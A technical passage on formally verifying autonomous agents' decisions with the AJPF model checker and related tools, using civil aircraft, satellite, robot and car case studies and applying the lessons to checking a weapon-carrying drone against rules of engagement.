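Once a rule is written as a formula, a tool can check a program against it. Engineers can describe the program in a simpler notation and check that description, or they can have the tool run the program itself. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), the model checker for Gwendolen agents, runs the program.

### How AJPF searches

A Gwendolen agent consists mainly of plans, which an interpreter written in Java reads and carries out. Java programs need a virtual machine, a piece of software that behaves like a computer. For a check, engineers replace the usual one with Java PathFinder, which came out of NASA's Ames Research Center. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain that this machine keeps backtrack points, so it can return to an earlier moment in a run and continue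 differently. The search goes as follows:

1. The engineers supply the agent program, the property and an environment model, which is Java code that takes the place of the sensors and other subsystems.
2. AJPF lets the agent take one reasoning step, then looks up its beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action to work out which parts of the property are true.
3. Wherever an input could differ, AJPF saves the state and continues with one of the possible values. It does the same where Java could run parallel tasks in more than one order.
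4. When a path ends, or reaches a state that AJPF has already explored, the search returns to the latest saved state and tries the next value.
5. If a path violates the property, AJPF stops and prints the path. If no untried values remain, it reports success.

The environment model represents a variable input as a request for a random value. In an ordinary run of the program, the request returns one value, as in a simulation. When the model checker runs the same line of code, it tries every value in the range, as Webster and colleagues describe.

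Consider again the faulty drone program that tests its authorisation when it selects the plan to aim and then fire, and never tests it again. With authorisation as the only input, the search is short:

| Input | What the program does | What AJPF does |
|---|---|---|
| No authorisation | Waits, which leaves it in its starting state | Recognises the state and goes back |
| Authorisation | Selects the plan and aims | Saves the state and continues |
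| Authorisation still in force | Fires | Finds no violation and goes back to the moment after aiming |
| Authorisation withdrawn | Fires | Finds a violation, stops and prints the path |

The printed path (authorisation, aim, withdrawal, fire) shows the engineers which input caused the violation and when the program should have checked its inputs again.

Properties with "eventually" need more bookkeeping, because no single state violates them. In the standard method, described in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the checker negates the property and turns the result into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and accepts it if it breaks the rule. Suppose the property is that a drone which believes it has received a recall order eventually believes it is turning back. The automaton enters a waiting state when the drone believes it has been recalled and leaves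 that state when the drone believes it is turning back. A violation is a loop that the program can repeat forever while the automaton waits. The checker therefore explores pairs of one program state and one automaton state, so it explores the same program state twice if that state can occur both with and without an unanswered recall. According to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies AJPF to agents with roles in an organisation, the tool saves work by building these pairs during the search.

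A specifier also needs to know the exact meanings of the operators in a property. In the definitions of Dennis and colleagues, an agent intends a goal only once it has selected a plan to achieve it, and the operator A refers to the last action that changed the environment. If an authorisation covers one shot, a sensible program deletes it after the shot. But "fire" is still the agent's last action until it acts again, so AJPF would report a violation of □ (A fire → B authorised) even though the shot was authorised. To avoid this, the program would have to keep the belief until its next action, or record separately what authorised the shot.

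### Keeping the search small

A program that always runs the same way has only one path to check, but every extra choice multiplies the number of paths. In Webster and colleagues' aircraft, the choices came from Java's parallel tasks and from uncertain inputs in the environment model. The researchers report that ordinary model checkers finish in seconds, while checkers that run the program can take hours or days.

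A small decision layer limits those inputs. The aircraft's sensors might report another aircraft 541.2 feet away, on a heading of 220.8 degrees, at 161.3 knots. If the agent stored these figures exactly, the distance alone could take 200,000 values, for distances up to 20,000 feet in tenths of a foot. Storing only whether the separation is safe reduces those 200,000 values to two.

The order in which messages arrive also affects the number of states to check. Suppose seven subsystems each send one of two messages, in any order. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of messages and 5,040 possible orders, which makes 645,120 sequences in a single round. If the agent instead polls the subsystems, asking them one at a time in a fixed order, only the 128 combinations remain. The Liverpool team used polling for their aircraft, partly to reduce the number of states and partly to keep the agent from receiving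 more messages than it could handle.

Polling delays messages, which would matter more on a weapon. If a withdrawal of authorisation arrives just after the agent has polled the radio, it has no effect until the next round. A drone could fire in between and still satisfy every property about its beliefs. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it poll the radio immediately before firing.

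### The Executive and its properties

The agent in the Liverpool study, the Executive, flies a simulated civil aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It moves through eleven flight phases, including emergency avoidance. Its seven subsystems handle air traffic control messages, detection of other aircraft, reports on weather and closed airspace, fuel, navigation, route planning and the condition of the vehicle. The Executive decides when to taxi, request a route or start avoiding another aircraft, while the flight control system operates the engine and control surfaces.

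The 23 properties fall into these types:

| Type | Origin | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance or height | Rules of the Air | 6 |
| Permission to taxi, line up and take off | Rules of the Air | 1 |
| Weather at the destination | Rules of the Air | 1 |
| Polling each subsystem again and again | Airmanship | 7 |
| Pursuing the mission, and stopping once it is complete | Airmanship | 2 |
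| Having a fuel reading before taxiing, cruising and approaching | Airmanship | 3 |
| Diverting around closed airspace | Airmanship | 2 |
| Deleting old fuel readings | Airmanship | 1 |

The total number of properties makes the coverage look broader than it is, because three of the collision rules share one formula and the seven polling properties are nearly identical. A commissioner should therefore pay more attention to which decisions the properties cover than to how many properties there are.

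Some of the airmanship properties would need care if applied to a weapon. One requires the Executive to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that this is strict, and a weapon that satisfied it could never abandon an attack. Another requires the Executive to stop trying once the mission is complete. The team found this almost too obvious to state for a human commander, but a program stops only if somebody has written a plan that makes it stop. A weapon's specification would therefore need a similar rule for a target that is already destroyed.

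The weaker of the two diversion properties requires the Executive to eventually believe that it has put a diversion into effect, which a program could satisfy by simply recording that belief. The stronger one requires the Executive to request a new route from the planner, receive one and give the order to fly it. For ROE, too, properties about what the program sends and does are harder to satisfy by accident than properties about what it records.

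### The fuel bug

The team tried the Executive in a flight simulator before checking it. When they ran the checker, most properties held but some failed, including the one about old fuel readings. It says that once the Executive has a belief about its fuel level, it must eventually delete that belief:

□ (B fuel(L, N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(L, N))

where L is the level and N is the number of the message that reported it. If an old reading stays in the database, the Executive will have two the next time it asks, and only one can be right. It might then approve a route for which it lacks the fuel.

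AJPF reported the violation after exploring 28 states in 5 minutes 41 seconds. The error message did not show the cause, so the team ran the check again in a slower mode that prints the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at every stage. In the state that caused the error, the Executive still held a reading of 200 litres. It also believed that it was waiting at the ramp at its destination, Sumburgh airport. The mission was over, which suggested that the fault was in the plans for approach and landing.

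Those plans were correct. The Executive requests its fuel level after landing, and a later plan deletes the reading. The team then checked the rest of the code and found that the Executive receives a fuel reading at three points: before it taxies out, before it approaches the destination, and before it taxies in. The code deleted only two of these readings. The missing deletion belonged to the planning before take-off, although the symptom appeared at the end of the mission. The team fixed the error by adding one instruction to a plan that runs after the route planner replies.

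The team then checked the corrected program against the same property:

| | Faulty program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Violation | No errors |
| Time | 5 min 41 s | 1 h 58 min 46 s |
| New states | 28 | 365 |
| Returns to a known state | 1 | 261 |
| Greatest depth of the search | 27 | 37 |
| Java instructions | 564 million | 1.69 billion |

The passing run took about 21 times as long as the failing one, because AJPF can stop at the first violation but has to explore every branch before it reports success. Anyone planning such work can expect a long run after each repair. The corrected program had few states, but it executed about 4.6 million Java instructions for each new one. Its printout also lists no end states. The Executive keeps polling after the mission, so the search could finish only because every path led back to a state that AJPF had already visited.

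Flight simulation had missed the bug because the aircraft had enough fuel in every trial, so a wrong reading never changed a decision. The bug might have appeared in a trial where the aircraft was minutes from Sumburgh without enough fuel to land. AJPF could find the bug without a fuel shortage, because the property concerns the stored reading, not its consequences. But somebody first had to think to write a property about deleting old readings. On a weapon, the same mistake could leave one target's authorisation in the database when the program moved on to the next target.

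### A separate model or the program itself

Checking a description of the program is much faster. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tried both methods in 2011 on an earlier version of the aircraft. They first described its control system in Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN, as four processes: the Executive, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The sensor unit and the navigation manager could raise alerts at any time. The team checked three Rules of the Air, on turning right to avoid a head-on collision, turning left near an aerodrome, and taxiing only with permission. SPIN confirmed each within milliseconds.

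Webster and colleagues then wrote the Executive in Gwendolen, with 44 plans, and checked the same rules with AJPF. Each check took minutes or hours. The Gwendolen agent was also the more complex program, and they attribute the slowdown to that complexity, so the times are not a clean comparison of the two tools.

The slower method, AJPF, also covers mistakes in the code. To test this, the team planted a typical programming error by removing the priority that the correct agent gives to avoiding a collision over navigation. Near an aerodrome, the altered agent would begin to turn right, away from an approaching aircraft, and then turn left to follow its route. AJPF found the fault when it checked the rule on head-on approaches. SPIN would have found it only if the person writing the Promela description had copied the mistake from the code. Someone working from the design documents would have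 included the intended priority, and the check would have passed.

The advantage disappears if the aircraft or weapon runs a program other than the one checked. Many existing systems use compiled languages such as Ada. A Promela or Gwendolen version of such a program is only a model of it, and Webster and colleagues warn that the model may be inaccurate. They suggest either using a formal method to derive the final code from the checked design or fielding the Gwendolen agent itself. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, count it as a benefit that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and that it does so beforehand, so the agent isn't slowed down.

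Even then, the working system contains parts that the search never examined. It runs on an ordinary virtual machine instead of Java PathFinder, and code that connects the agent to real sensors replaces the environment model. A certifying authority would also have to trust the checker. Webster and colleagues write that AJPF would need rigorous qualification of its own before aviation regulators could accept its results.

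In the 2011 study, the team later refined the agent so that it turned left if the approaching aircraft appeared to be turning left. This broke the property that the agent always turns right, so they rewrote the property as three separate cases, all of which passed. The change is defensible because a good pilot would do the same as the new agent. But an assessor who saw only the final results would not know that the team had changed the property to fit the program. For a weapon, the record should show who approved such a change.

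### Passing without firing

A rule about when a program may fire holds vacuously if the program never fires. This can result from a cautious design or from a mistake. Suppose the plan for firing requires the belief "identified", but the perception layer supplies "target_identified". The plan can never apply, so the program satisfies every property of the form "if it fires, then it believes ...".

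The environment model can also leave part of the program unchecked. Webster and colleagues point out that in a detailed simulation of air traffic, another aircraft may never approach head-on. The sensor then never raises an alert, so the search never reaches the code that handles alerts.

In a recent civil example, *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) added a Gwendolen agent to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The agent has a single plan. When it receives the belief "too_close", which means that an obstacle is within 5 centimetres, it orders the robot to stop and records the belief "stopped". AJPF confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. However, the environment model printed in the article never supplies "too_close", only "stopped" or nothing. The printed code is a snippet, so an assessor would have to check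 whether the complete code supplies the missing belief. If it doesn't, the property would pass even with the plan deleted. In laboratory tests, the team moved obstacles into the robot's way and it stopped every time, which is good evidence that the plan works, whatever the model check covered.

An assessor can detect a vacuous pass by running further checks that should fail. The table compares a working drone program with one that has the mismatched belief names.

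| Check | Working program | Program that can never fire |
|---|---|---|
| If it fires, it believes it is authorised | passes | passes |
| It never fires | **fails** | passes |
| If it fires, it does not believe it is authorised | **fails** | passes |
| The original property, after someone deletes the authorisation test from the plan | **fails** | passes |

The check that the program never fires is the most useful, because its counterexample is a complete run that ends in a shot. A military lawyer can read that run and judge whether the weapon should fire in that situation. The assessor should repeat the check for every plan that can release a weapon, because the program might fire at vehicles but never reach its plan for boats.

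Checking the opposite property in the third row can also expose a clerical error. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a longer report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues on the SPIN and AJPF work, prints the taxiing rule with an extra "not", so that whenever the aircraft believes it is taxiing, it must not believe that it has clearance. This is probably a typing mistake, since the conference paper states the rule correctly. But an aircraft that never taxied would satisfy both versions. An assessor should read the formulas in the checker's input file, because those in a report may differ.

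Some newer tools make the distinction explicit. Mendez and Brännström (2026), in *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a rule active at a given step if its precondition is true, and passive otherwise. A step is valid if the rule is passive, or if it is active and its requirement is met. Their software checks recorded sequences of states and actions, so it does not cover every possible run. Even so, a verification report could easily include how often each rule was active. A count of zero would reveal a vacuous pass.

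### Other ways to check BDI programs

AJPF is the most prominent of several tools. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes an early method that translated programs in the BDI language AgentSpeak into Promela or Java so that existing model checkers could analyze them. The paper itself proposes an agent that runs a model checker during operation, using a model built in advance, to compare the likely results of its choices. GOAL, another BDI language, has its own program checker.

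Other researchers have concentrated on the outside world. In 2022 Archibald, Calder and colleagues, in *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, encoded a patrol drone's program as bigraphs, a notation that shows where things are and how they are connected. Rewriting rules turn one bigraph into the next, and together they produce every state that the program and its surroundings can reach. The drone was a small invented example that looks for objects of interest, such as missing people, and parks in bad weather. The team checked that it never flies back to base through bad weather, and found two ways in which it could:

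- The weather turns bad and the drone begins to park. Before it has finished, something appears for it to detect, which completes the patrol goal, and the drone abandons parking and flies home.
- The weather turns bad just after a detection, and the plan for returning does not test the weather.

In both faults, as with the drone that aims and then fires without checking again, the situation changes after the program has committed to an action. The team made good weather a condition for completing the patrol and gave the return flight its own weather test. The corrected design passed. It had 282 states, up from 167, and the software took 129 seconds to generate them, up from 54.

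Both designs failed another property, that the drone always finishes its task. The object may never appear, or the weather may turn bad every time the drone is about to leave. No program could guarantee success under these conditions, so a failed check does not always mean that the program is at fault.

Archibald and colleagues argue that earlier work, including AJPF, examined agents in only some of their possible environments. That is hard to reconcile with the method of Dennis and colleagues, which explores all combinations of the inputs an agent can receive. In both approaches, "all" covers only what the environment model allows, and in the drone example bad weather always passes eventually. Usefully, the bigraph method has the drone learn the effect of an action only when it next perceives its surroundings, whereas the nuclear robot records that it has stopped as soon as it gives the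 order. However, the bigraph tools check an encoding of the program rather than the code that would fly the drone, and the encoding could differ from that code.

Theorem provers are another option. Archibald and colleagues cite a verification of BDI agents in Isabelle/HOL, which checks each step of a mathematical proof. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that with many interacting agents, model checking can become as impractical as exhaustive testing, and that tools such as Isabelle, Coq and Lean allow more general analyses. A single proof could then hold for any number of drones, and language models can now help construct it.

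### Checking the parts around the agent

AJPF can check only agent programs, so several teams have combined it with other tools. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020) uses AJPF for the agent in a simulated Mars rover, the verification language Dafny for the agent's interface with its environment, and the notation CSP for the software that carries out the agent's actions. Monitors check the running simulation for breaches of the design assumptions. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives each part of a robot a contract stating what it guarantees. The agent's guarantees become AJPF properties, so a proof about the agent can support an argument about the whole robot.

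*Safe-ROS* applied this combination to a physical robot. The robot's navigation software plans routes with unverified methods, and a small program called the orchestrator passes the resulting speed commands to the wheels. When the Gwendolen agent orders a stop, the orchestrator replaces those commands with zero. Benjumea and colleagues proved this in Dafny for a model of the orchestrator, but the working program is in Python. According to the article's text, the robot may move again once the stop signals cease, whereas in the Dafny model it may move again only after a message that explicitly cancels the stop. Another part of the code may send that message, but an assessor should look for this kind of gap between model and program. The original requirement also said that the robot must stop "immediately", but AJPF cannot express time limits, so the team proved only that the agent eventually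 believes it has stopped.

As of 2026, many new agents use a large language model to choose their actions and have no written plans to check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes how to apply model checking to them. The state contains the task, the memory and the history of actions, and the checker treats the language model as a component that might return anything. A proof then shows that the surrounding software blocks a forbidden action whatever the model proposes. For a weapon, this could establish that it never fires without authorisation, much as verifying a governor would, but not that the model chooses sensible targets.

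*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) presents a system in which language models infer what each piece of code is supposed to do. A model checker then tests the code on every input up to a fixed bound and gives either a concrete counterexample or a guarantee within that bound. If the bound were ten steps, the check would miss a drone that fired after a withdrawal at step eleven. Inferring the specification is an even greater risk for ROE, because a language model that reads a program with no authorisation test might conclude that the program does not need one. The properties therefore have to come from the commander's orders.

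## Choosing a model of the world to check against

Engineers can model the environment in two ways. A message model contains only the reports that the decision layer can receive, such as "aircraft approaching head-on". A physical model contains positions, speeds and headings, and calculates from them which reports the sensors would send. A message model covers every path through the program's decisions, but it contains no distances, so it cannot check a rule that specifies one. A physical model can check such a rule, but only for the encounters its builders include. The published examples are all civil, not military.

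### Letting any message arrive

To build a message model, Dennis and colleagues work out from the software which reports the agent could receive. Their satellite, for example, can learn that it is close to its assigned position or that a thruster has broken. Each time the satellite acts, AJPF tries every permitted combination of reports without modelling the orbit, so it covers the runs in which the action worked and those in which it did not.

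The method exposed faults that simulation and hardware tests had missed. These faults arose when information changed quickly, for instance when a thruster broke after the satellite had abandoned its manoeuvre, or when it reported a new failure after a repair. The team added plans for these cases.

Covering more combinations takes much longer, as Dennis and colleagues found when they let thrusters fail. The properties in these three checks differ slightly, so their times are only roughly comparable.

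| Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 10 s |
| One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| Three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The check with one thruster tested a stronger property, that the satellite recovers from the failure and still reaches its position. Extending that property to all three thrusters made the problem too large to check. In practice, "any message" means any message on a list that engineers have shortened until the check finishes. The team also assumed that reasoning takes no time, so in the model reports change only when the agent acts. On a weapon, a message withdrawing authorisation could arrive while the program was still choosing a plan, and a model built this way would omit that case.

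A message model also includes combinations of messages that seem impossible. In a cruise-control example, AJPF checked cases in which the driver braked and accelerated at once. A violation that occurs only with such a combination may be a false alarm, although a broken sensor could produce that combination.

When Dennis and colleagues need to exclude something, they write the exclusion into the property. One such property is that if every requested plan arrives and every plan works, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position. Anyone who reads the result can see what it assumes, whereas an assumption in the code of a physical model is much easier to miss. This is their main argument for message models, and it is a good one for a reviewer who did not build the model.

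### The 500-foot check

With a message model, Webster and colleagues could prove that the Executive, the agent that flies their simulated aircraft, reacts to a 500-foot alert, but not that it stays 500 feet from other aircraft. To prove the separation, they built a physical model, which Webster, Cameron and colleagues first described in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*. The 500-foot rule is about low flying, and the team assumed that the same distance is safe between aircraft.

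The team started from one encounter in a flight simulator. An intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft and never changes course. At 20,000 feet the sensor raises an alert, the Executive orders emergency avoidance, and the aircraft turns right. Once the intruder is out of range, the aircraft turns left to resume its route. The team copied the headings and the time between the turns into a Java model that tracks heading, speed, latitude and longitude, and keeps both aircraft at a constant altitude. They also cut the Executive down to the plans it needs for this manoeuvre, so the result covers a smaller program than the one they checked against the message model.

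The property is

□ ¬B separationUnsafe

The environment model gives the Executive this belief exactly when the distance between the aircraft falls below 500 feet. The belief therefore depends on the actual distance in the model, regardless of what the simulated sensor can measure. To rule out a vacuous pass, an assessor should repeat the check with a limit that ought to make it fail, such as 1,200 feet.

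With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, nothing varies, so AJPF explores a single run. Webster and colleagues concede that this resembles a test, but reply that the checker examines the property at every step and prints the path to any error. This is useful, but the check still covers only one run. Webster and colleagues then varied the sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the rule held in all 1,001 runs.

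Those runs vary only the sensor's range. The intruder's speed, heading and starting point stayed the same, and the team suggests varying them too, though the check would take longer. The one-metre steps were probably finer than necessary. In the first version of the model, the smallest separation was 944 feet at the shortest sensor range and 1,129 feet at the longest, about 5.65 per cent of the range each time. If that proportion holds at shorter ranges, the rule would fail at a sensor range of about 8,850 feet. That figure would probably be more useful to a buyer than the 1,001 passes, because it shows how much sensor range the aircraft could lose before it broke the rule.

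### Comparing the model with a flight simulator

The team next compared the physical model with the simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet.

| | Minimum separation | Excess over the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | |
| Physical model with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Physical model with gradual turns | 929 feet | 109 feet |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6 degrees instantly. In the simulator it turned at 0.83 degrees a second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds while the intruder kept approaching. Adding this turn rate to the model removed 200 feet of the discrepancy. The team repeated the check over all the sensor ranges, and the rule still held. Webster and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining 109 feet may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which the model omits.

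Both versions of the model err in the dangerous direction by predicting more separation than the simulator does. With a 500-foot limit, the error does not change the result at this range. The improved model clears the limit by 429 feet, about four times the 109-foot discrepancy, and the simulated aircraft clears it by 320. With a 900-foot limit, the model would pass by 29 feet while the simulated aircraft broke the rule by 80. One remedy is to add the known discrepancy to the limit before checking. The model would then need 1,009 feet of separation, so its 929 would correctly fail.

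That remedy only works if the discrepancy is never larger than 109 feet, and one comparison at one sensor range can't show that. At a sensor range of 16,700 feet, the first version of the model gave a separation of 944 feet. If it overstated the separation by 309 feet there too, the simulated aircraft would pass at 635 feet, still legal but by a much smaller margin. On the same assumption, the rule would fail at a sensor range of about 14,300 feet rather than 8,850. The simulator is also software, and the aircraft was a virtual prototype, so nobody could compare either figure with a real flight.

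### Why more detail can mean fewer cases

A more realistic model can make a proof less general, because a physical model produces only some of the sequences of reports that a message model allows. For example, if no aircraft happens to approach head-on in a simulation of air traffic, the proof doesn't cover that case.

Suppose the Executive polls its sensor ten times, and the alert is either on or off each time. A message model covers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. In a physical model with one intruder that comes into range and later leaves, the alert can be on for at most one unbroken stretch. This allows 56 of the 1,024 sequences, including the one in which the alert never comes on.

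A fault could lie in the other 968. In an early version of the Executive, one plan responds to an alert by saving the current flight phase and switching to emergency avoidance, and another restores the saved phase when the alert ends. The published code for the first plan does not check whether the aircraft is already avoiding something. If a second intruder raised an alert during the manoeuvre, the program could save "emergency avoidance" as the phase to return to. A message model that allowed repeated alerts would reach this case, but a physical model with one intruder never would.

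Webster and colleagues therefore advise using several environment models of varying detail. For a weapon, engineers could check the whole program against a message model for rules about permission and reaction, then use a physical model for rules that contain numbers. The verification record should state which model each property was verified against. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "complies with the 500-foot rule" means that the program reacts to an alert or that the aircraft kept its distance in one kind of encounter.

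### A stand-off distance from a hospital

Suppose a drone's orders forbid it to attack within 500 metres of a hospital. A message model can show that the drone fires only if it believes the target is clear of the hospital. To check the 500 metres, a physical model would have to contain:

- the outline of the hospital, because the edge of a large building may be 100 metres closer than its centre;
- the target's position, its speed and the directions in which it can move;
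- the possible error in the measured positions of the target and the hospital;
- the delay between the program's last check and the release of the weapon;
- the weapon's flight time, and whether it follows a moving target or falls on a fixed point;
- the distance by which the weapon may miss.

The engineers would also have to ask the commander what the 500 metres refers to. It could be the distance from the hospital to the target when the drone fires, or to the point where the weapon lands.

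Suppose the commander means the point of impact, and the weapon follows a truck that can travel at up to 15 metres a second. The program's last check comes 2 seconds before release, and the weapon flies for 10 seconds. In those 12 seconds the truck can move 180 metres closer to the hospital. If the position error is at most 20 metres and the weapon can miss by 10, the drone must hold fire unless it measures a distance of at least

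500 + 180 + 20 + 10 = 710 metres.

If the perception layer reported "clear" at 500 metres, the weapon could land 290 metres from the hospital, and the program would still pass verification against the message model.

Running the cases one at a time soon becomes impractical. Testing 21 speeds, 36 directions, 61 starting distances and 5 delays takes 230,580 runs and still leaves the values in between unchecked. The calculation covers every direction and every speed up to 15 metres a second at once. Engineers can therefore prove the safe distance mathematically and use AJPF to show that the program respects it.

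### Combining proofs about decisions and motion

Dennis and colleagues divided the work in this way for a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. Other researchers, Loos and colleagues, had already used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with continuous motion, to prove that a car obeying a certain distance formula never hits the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the following car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes weakly, while the leading car brakes as hard as it can. In symbols, the gap must exceed

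vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b − w²/2B

where v and w are the speeds of the following and leading cars, ε is the reaction time, A is the greatest acceleration, b is the weakest braking and B is the hardest.

For example, suppose both cars travel at 30 metres a second, the reaction time is 1 second, A is 2, b is 5 and B is 8. The follower covers 31 metres while accelerating and 102.4 while braking, a total of 133.4. The leader stops in 56.25 metres, so the gap must be more than 77.15 metres.

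In the combined system, the environment evaluates the formula and reports "safe" when the gap is large enough. AJPF proved

□ (A accelerate → B safe)

KeYmaera's proof covers the continuous range of speeds and distances, and AJPF's proof covers the agent's goals and plans, which would be cumbersome to write in KeYmaera's language.

The KeYmaera proof also requires a moving car to brake whenever the gap is unsafe, which the AJPF property does not guarantee. A car that held its speed would satisfy the AJPF property and could still crash. The agent has a plan for braking when it stops believing that it is safe, but the property does not cover that plan. A complete argument would have to show that the agent brakes within the reaction time, which AJPF cannot express.

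AJPF would not detect a mistake in the formula either. If a programmer left out the 30 metres that the follower covers at its original speed before it reacts, the required gap would shrink to about 47 metres and the property would still pass.

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) studies platoons, which are convoys of cars that drive close together under automatic control. It uses AJPF to check each vehicle's decisions and Uppaal, a separate model checker for timed systems, to check the timing of the whole platoon. It assumes that vehicles change lanes safely.

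In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) replaced the assumption with a component they could check. Each vehicle reserves the road it occupies plus its braking distance, and claims space in another lane before moving there. Overlapping reservations count as a collision even if the vehicles never touch. The agent program needed only minor changes, so the team kept the earlier proofs about its decisions and concentrated on the timing. A weapons programme could save effort in the same way when replacing one component, provided the new one still met the old proofs' assumptions.

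At NASA, Humphrey and Muñoz checked part of the decision logic of ICAROUS, prototype software for civil drones (*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*). Other work had formally verified its algorithms for avoiding aircraft and staying out of forbidden zones. Humphrey and Muñoz's model leaves out exact positions and lets the drone take one to three time steps to reach each waypoint. Using the model checker SPIN, they traced a known problem with starting the flight plan to errors in the logic and proposed fixes. The model includes no other aircraft or forbidden zones, so checking it does not yet show that the decision logic uses the verified algorithms correctly.

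A different approach analyses decisions and motion together. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) calculates the whole region each vehicle could reach and follows every decision its program could take from there. If a sensor has a bounded error, the analysis considers every reading the error allows. It therefore covers the values that a sweep in one-metre steps skips. The tool verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes, such as cruising or changing lanes, in 90 seconds on an ordinary laptop. On scenarios with many agents it ran about ten times faster than a rival tool, JuliaReach, but it calculated looser regions, which can produce warnings about collisions that could never happen.

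Dennis and colleagues objected that joint analysis works poorly for complicated decisions and usually checks a model instead of the program itself. *Verse* partly overcomes the second objection, because engineers can analyse and simulate the same Python code and sometimes run it on the vehicle. The first objection still partly applies, because each agent in *Verse* chooses among only a few modes. For the hospital rule, the tool could cover a continuous range of truck speeds and position errors, but engineers would first have to reduce the drone's goals and plans to a similarly short list of modes.

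## When every available action breaks a rule

A drone can always obey a rule against firing within 500 metres of a hospital by holding fire. Suppose it must also defend an aid convoy, and attackers start shooting at the convoy from a house 300 metres from a hospital. The drone must then break either the hospital rule by firing or the order to defend the convoy by holding fire. The property "it never breaks a rule" now fails for every program, so engineers cannot use it to distinguish good programs from bad ones. They could make the check pass by leaving such attacks out of the environment model, but then the proof would not cover the program's hardest choice, which is which rule to break.

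Orders that only prohibit firing cannot conflict, because a drone that holds fire obeys all of them. Conflicts arise when the orders include a duty to act, or when the machine cannot stop. An aircraft that is running out of fuel has to land somewhere, and landing at any site it can reach may break a rule. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proposed a weaker property for civil aircraft, that the agent breaks a rule only if it believes every other option is at least as bad.

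### How Ethan ranks bad plans

Their agent language, Ethan, extends Gwendolen. In normal flight, an Ethan agent uses its ordinary plans, which the team assumes are ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air. The agent uses the ethical ranking only when no ordinary plan applies or every applicable one has failed. It then sends its goal and a list of ethical principles to a separate planner, which returns new plans, each labeled with the principles it risks violating. In the prototype, this planner was a stand-in with ready-made answers for each scenario.

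The principles come from a general list: do not harm people, animals, the aircraft itself or property, in that order of importance. The designers turn this list into concrete principles for each phase of flight, because moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Each concrete principle has a rank, and a higher number means a worse violation. The agent compares two plans as follows:

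1. It counts each plan's violations at the highest rank. The plan with fewer is better.
2. If the numbers are equal, it compares the plans at the next rank down, and so on.
3. If the plans tie at every rank, they are equally ethical.

In one scenario, the simulated aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three unsafe ones.

| Rank and principle | Field with power lines | Field with people | Empty public road |
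|---|---|---|---|
| 5: do not collide with people | | violated | |
| 4: do not damage critical infrastructure | violated | | violated |
| 3: do not collide with objects on the ground | violated | | |
| 2: obey the 500-foot rule | violated | violated | violated |
| 1: do not damage own aircraft | violated | | |

Rank 5 rules out the field with people. The other two sites tie at rank 4, and the road wins at rank 3. Counting violations would not have settled the choice, because the road and the field with people have two each.

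Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a version with a fourth option, landing in an empty field, which breaks no rule. They had the model checker try every combination of available sites (15 if at least one site is available). It confirmed that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field.

The ranking records whether a plan violates a principle, but not how badly, so a field with one person in it gets the same label as a field with fifty. No number of lower-ranked violations outweighs a higher-ranked one, so a plan with a slight risk to one person ranks below a plan that is certain to wreck a power line.

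### What the checker proved about Ethan

The figures in the 2013 article come from a different scenario. Another aircraft approaches head-on, the agent turns right as the Rules of the Air require, and the intruder keeps coming. The agent has no other ordinary plan, so it asks the planner, which returns these:

| Plan | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule to turn right (2) |
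| Return to base | Do not collide with aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Do not collide with aircraft (4); do not collide with objects on the ground (3); the 500-foot rule (2) |

The agent turns left. When the intruder matches that turn too, it returns to base.

The team checked one property for each of the four principles. The one for the gravest principle was, in simplified notation,

□ (B violates(aircraft) → B othersViolate(aircraft))

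One property is that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks hitting another aircraft, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried carries the same risk. The other three properties have the same form, with a longer list of violations in the second part. In the environment model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the plans could succeed or fail in any order. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

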